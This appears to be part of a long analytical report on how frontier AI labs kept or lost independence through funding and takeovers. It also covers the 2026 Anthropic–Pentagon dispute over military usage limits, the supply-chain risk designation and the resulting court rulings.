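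Murati's need for compute is a more serious threat to her independence. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 billion or more. That is several times what the lab has raised, even counting the round under discussion.

Nvidia's interests differ from those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It sells chips to nearly everyone, so it gains when many labs compete to buy them, and it has reason to worry when Google, which designs its own chips, absorbs a lab. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips before Nvidia invested. Nvidia may therefore be helping both labs avoid being absorbed by its rivals, in exchange for their dependence on its hardware.

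### DeepSeek's hedge fund and Mistral's European backers

DeepSeek went years without outside investors because its founder's hedge fund paid for its research. Liang Wenfeng had already built the fund, a Chinese firm called High-Flyer that uses AI to trade, when he founded the lab in 2023. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls tightened. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the lab's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was.

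DeepSeek, like DeepMind, relied on a parent company for money, but Liang Wenfeng ran both DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, so their leadership had no conflicting goals. DeepSeek could therefore wait until 2026 to sell shares to outsiders, when its models were famous and Liang could keep control. Other labs would find this hard to copy because few founders have a profitable hedge fund.

Mistral has no parent company. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, and two researchers from Meta founded it in Paris in 2023 and have financed it through ordinary funding rounds. It benefits from having some backers and customers who want a European alternative to American AI. ASML, which led the 2025 round, would have little to gain if an American company bought Mistral and moved its work out of Europe. Mensch said in January 2025 that the company was not for sale. The French government can also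 block foreign takeovers of companies that do AI research, which gives it a say in who may own Mistral.

Mistral also has backers from outside Europe. American venture investors and Nvidia own shares, and South Korea's Samsung led the 2026 round. The backers are probably best described as a group with no member large enough to take over.

### Sorting the outcomes

The table lists 12 labs, including three from earlier parts of the story. "Absorbed" means a larger company took either the lab itself or its leaders and core technology.

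| Lab | Who controlled it | Main funder | Leadership break | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | Founders and investors, then Google | Google | None before the sale; Hassabis gave up the top job in 2026 | Absorbed in 2014; now a division |
| Inflection | Founders and investors; PBC | Microsoft and other investors | Leaders went to Microsoft in 2024 | Absorbed; a small company remained |
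| Adept | Founders and investors | Venture investors | Two co-founders left in the first year; the others went to Amazon in 2024 | Absorbed; a small company remained |
| Character.AI | Founders and investors | Venture investors, then Google's fee | Founders went to Google in 2024 | Absorbed; the rest is bankrupt, with a sale pending |
| xAI | Musk; dropped benefit status by 2024 | Musk and private investors | All 11 co-founders reportedly left | Absorbed by SpaceX, which Musk also controls |
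| Stability AI | Mostaque | Venture investors | Founder resigned in 2024 | Separate, after a rescue; no longer near the frontier |
| SSI | Not public; Sutskever leads it | Venture investors, then Nvidia | Chief executive left for Meta in 2025 | Separate |
| Thinking Machines | Murati; PBC | Venture investors and Nvidia | At least four co-founders left | Separate |
| DeepSeek | Liang | High-Flyer, then Chinese investors | None at the top | Separate |
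| Mistral | Not public in detail | A mix of European, American and Asian investors | None at the top | Separate |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit board | Microsoft, then many investors | Altman's five-day dismissal in 2023 | Separate |
| Anthropic | Founders and a trust; PBC | Amazon, Google and many others | None at the top | Separate and listed |

Legal structure is a poor predictor of which of these labs stayed independent. Three of the five that began with a nonprofit or public-benefit commitment (OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines) avoided absorption, or 60%, compared with four of the seven that apparently had no such commitment, or 57%. But xAI, one of the first five, had dropped its benefit status well before SpaceX took it over. Counting xAI in the other group changes the rates to 75% (three of four) and 50% (four of eight), which makes legal structure look like a useful predictor.

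Public-benefit corporations (PBCs) differ widely in their governance, and the form was never mainly a defense against takeovers. Inflection had only a PBC's flexible duty, whereas Anthropic also has a trust and special shares. The comparison is therefore fair evidence against relying on the PBC form for independence, but weak evidence about stronger designs.

Losing a leader does not predict absorption either. Four of the seven labs that stayed separate had suffered a serious disruption in their leadership, as had two of the five absorbed labs (Adept and xAI) before their deals. A more useful distinction may be whether the person investors had backed wanted to stay. Sutskever, Murati and Mensch turned buyers away, while Hassabis, Suleyman, Luan and Shazeer accepted them. This distinction separates the two groups almost perfectly, but mainly because agreeing to a deal is part of being absorbed,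 so it does not explain why some leaders agreed.

Funding best explains why some labs stayed independent and others were absorbed, and it fits 11 of the 12 labs. Six of the seven that stayed independent could pay for their next models without giving any one company control. The five absorbed labs either could not or doubted that they could for long. The exception, Stability, ran out of money but no larger company absorbed it, perhaps because its best researchers had already left.

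Even so, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than nine months before its leaders left. A lab's cash seems to matter less than whether investors expect it to keep up with competitors, which they judge partly by its researchers and its leader. Funding may be as much a sign of a lab's strength as a cause of it. It is also much easier to conclude that a lab could not have raised more money once it has sold itself.

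### Why a dozen cases cannot settle the cause

These 12 labs are not a random sample. They are famous, usually because they succeeded or because their end made news, so any lab that closed quietly in 2023 is missing. The table also omits Canada's Cohere and Israel's AI21 Labs, among others. If well-funded labs sometimes fail without attracting much attention, the table overstates how much funding protects a lab.

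With so few labs, chance alone can produce an impressive pattern. If a coin toss gave each lab a yes-or-no trait, the trait would match at least ten of the 12 outcomes, in one direction or the other, about 4% of the time. With 20 such traits, the chance that at least one would fit this well is better than even. People who study these labs have considered far more than 20 possible explanations, including the founders' personalities, the country and the choice of chips.

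The cases are also connected. Suleyman helped build two of the absorbed labs, and Google was the buyer in two of the five absorptions. Three of the deals happened within a five-month period in 2024, when large companies had good reason to expect regulators to fight an ordinary purchase. If the companies structured those deals to avoid such a fight, the three are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

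A better test would compare labs that were alike until something outside their control changed. Comparing two labs with similar models and staff, one of which lost its funder for reasons unrelated to the lab, would be better evidence of how money matters than the whole table. The closest available cases are Meta's 2025 bids for SSI and Thinking Machines. Both labs were young, rich and led by former OpenAI executives, and both refused. Their refusals show that a lab with cash and a determined leader can turn down one of the world's richest companies. But neither lab was short of money, so these cases can't show what would have happened if one had been.

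## Can a lab refuse its own government?

When SSI and Thinking Machines turned Meta down, the worst Meta could do was hire away some of their staff. But a government can stop buying from a lab that refuses it, forbid other companies to deal with the lab, or try to force the lab to supply its product. In February 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with all three because the company would not let the military use its models for two purposes.

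### Two limits in a military contract

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems kill without a person deciding to.

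Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not read the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

That fall, the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

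Hegseth argued that the military must be able to use a model for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier with its own list of exceptions would have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave two examples. He said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which could be dangerous in combat. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation.

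Press reports identified this as the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth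 would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use while also claiming that the government could not do without it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

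The formal justification came afterward, in Michael's four-page risk memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth made the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote that they were "very close."

### What each measure threatened

A supply-chain risk designation keeps a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems because someone could use them to attack or disable those systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. Hegseth applied the designation to Anthropic under two laws, in addition to the orders he and Trump had posted online.

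| Government action | What it blocked | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post of February 27 | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | A California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's post the same day | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | The same court blocked it |
| Designation under a 2010 law, known as Section 3252 | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | The same court struck it down |
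| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | In force; an appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic the most. Read literally, it would have cut the company off from its main cloud suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military. Neither post cited a law that allowed such a boycott, and Section 3252 covers only certain military systems. The three cloud companies said in March that they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defense work.

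Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense.

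The 2018 law alone posed a smaller threat to Anthropic. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under it, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. Anthropic had estimated that cancellations could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

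### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the other three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that they had broken the 2010 law, which lets officials act only when there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

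The government's account of that risk had changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But a model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot access it. The government then argued that the company might secretly alter the next version. Lin saw nothing in the record explaining why the Pentagon's own tests of each new version would miss such a change. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

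Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product and so deny the government its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Katsas also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might fail during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

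Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage," and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary, and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own words describe different threats.

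The two laws have different definitions, so both courts could be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that officials would not have gone so far without Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit concluded that officials excluded the company because it refused a contract term they considered essential.

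On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other labs agreed to

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said it contained the two principles Anthropic had defended. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and it barred them from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic's limits would have applied even if those rules changed.

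OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and some of its engineers with security clearances would be involved. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked a few days later. He later apologized for the memo's tone.

OpenAI's customers and staff reacted quickly to the deal. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on February 28 as on the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." Within days, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. But employees did not revolt on the scale of November 2023, when their shares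 were also at risk.

Musk's xAI had already agreed to let its models be used for any lawful purpose in classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and some filed a court brief on its side. OpenAI itself opposed the designation but took on the work.

The outcome for the military, at least, fits the view that competition leaves labs little choice. Anthropic could keep its own models out of uses it thought unsafe, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a rival's. Its refusal may still have helped OpenAI's critics get the extra clause.

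### What let Anthropic hold out

Anthropic's legal form probably mattered less to its refusal than its admirers might hope. OpenAI signed, although its business is also a public benefit corporation (PBC) and is overseen by a nonprofit. When Anthropic refused, directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust were not yet a majority of the board and the founders' special voting share did not exist, so neither of the company's best-known protections can explain the decision. PBC status may have reassured directors that they could put the company's purpose ahead of a contract, but directors of an ordinary company could have defended the same choice as good for its reputation.

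Agreement among the founders is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded," and all seven co-founders stayed. A split at the top would have given the Pentagon someone else to negotiate with. But no similar lab with divided founders exists for comparison, and founder control did not lead xAI or Google to refuse.

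Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than Anthropic earned in a single day in the second quarter of 2026, and the company had just raised $30 billion. A lab that depended on military work or was about to run out of cash would have found it much harder to refuse. The possible loss of several billion dollars was far more serious, and Amodei knew of that threat when he refused.

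Anthropic refused a month before Judge Lin's first order, so court protection cannot explain the refusal, though it may explain why the company survived it so comfortably. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, since its valuation had risen and it was still speaking freely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed this to its own injunction, which had kept the worst measures from taking effect.

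The designation under the 2018 law is a partial test because no court suspended it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that May and about $1.5 trillion in November, so the company could survive that measure. Defense News reported that Anthropic still says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. Nobody knows how it would have done under Hegseth's full boycott, which was in effect for only about four weeks.

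The effect of public support is the hardest to separate from the other factors. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union all filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic. So did the main technology trade groups, whose members include its suppliers and competitors. This support may have reassured customers, but most of it came after the decision, and the judges who ruled against Anthropic had read the same briefs.

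The government's need for Claude gave Anthropic another kind of leverage. In April 2026, after briefing officials at several agencies, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. On April 17, Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials, and press reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Officials were seeking help from a company they had called a threat to national security seven weeks earlier, and they might not have met with a lab that had a weaker product.

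### Would a quieter refusal have worked?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor before the dispute. The company supported AI regulation that the White House opposed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that backs such rules. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump fund. In the leaked memo, Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. Amodei had a stake in the dispute, but Trump's post did call Anthropic a "radical left, woke company."

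People who think leaders' political skill decides what happens to a lab could therefore argue that Amodei handled the Pentagon badly. His private emails were respectful, and the two sides seemed close to a deal even after the designation. But he published a long essay on AI and surveillance in January, gave a newspaper interview in February and rejected Hegseth's demand in public. In his memo, Michael complained about this publicity as well as the contract terms.

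If Lin is right about the government's motives, a company that refused quietly might have lost the contract and little else. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal itself was the problem, and discretion would not have saved Anthropic. Michael's email of March 4 supports Lin's view, since it suggests that officials were still willing to bargain over the terms. Hegseth's January 9 order to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because it came before most of the publicity.

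Amodei's later talks with the White House suggest that a lab can repair some of the damage without giving in, but they did not end the dispute with the Pentagon, and the administration continued to defend all its measures in court. A lab also loses some of its independence if it can keep the rest only by never criticizing the government.

### Should a company set these limits at all?

Many people who dislike how Hegseth behaved still think he was right about who should decide. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can stop illegal orders. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. An aircraft maker does not pick which lawful missions its planes may fly. If the few companies able to build frontier models all adopted the same restriction, they would in effect set military policy for the country.

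A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work, but a supplier that insists on two limits this year may want a third next year. The government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he did not claim a right to keep the contract. A lab's conditions are not much of a veto when the Pentagon can turn to another supplier, as it did within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. They would be closer to a veto if only one lab had a good enough model, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests he thought Claude would be hard to replace.

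"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard where the law is out of date. If AI lets officials combine legally obtained data into detailed records of millions of people's lives, Congress may never have considered whether to allow it. The democratic remedy is for Congress to pass a law, which would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. Until Congress decides, each supplier has to choose whether to provide the tool.

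The argument from democracy also applies to the punishment. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws and limited what a defense secretary could do under them. If it meant those laws to be used against saboteurs, an official who uses them to win a contract dispute is overriding elected lawmakers as well as a company. As a customer, a government can insist on its own terms without claiming the power to ruin a supplier that rejects them.

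The outcome of the case also matters to other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Henderson wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI's contract now contains a limit on domestic surveillance. If a defense secretary asked OpenAI to remove it, the ruling would let the secretary threaten the company with the same label.
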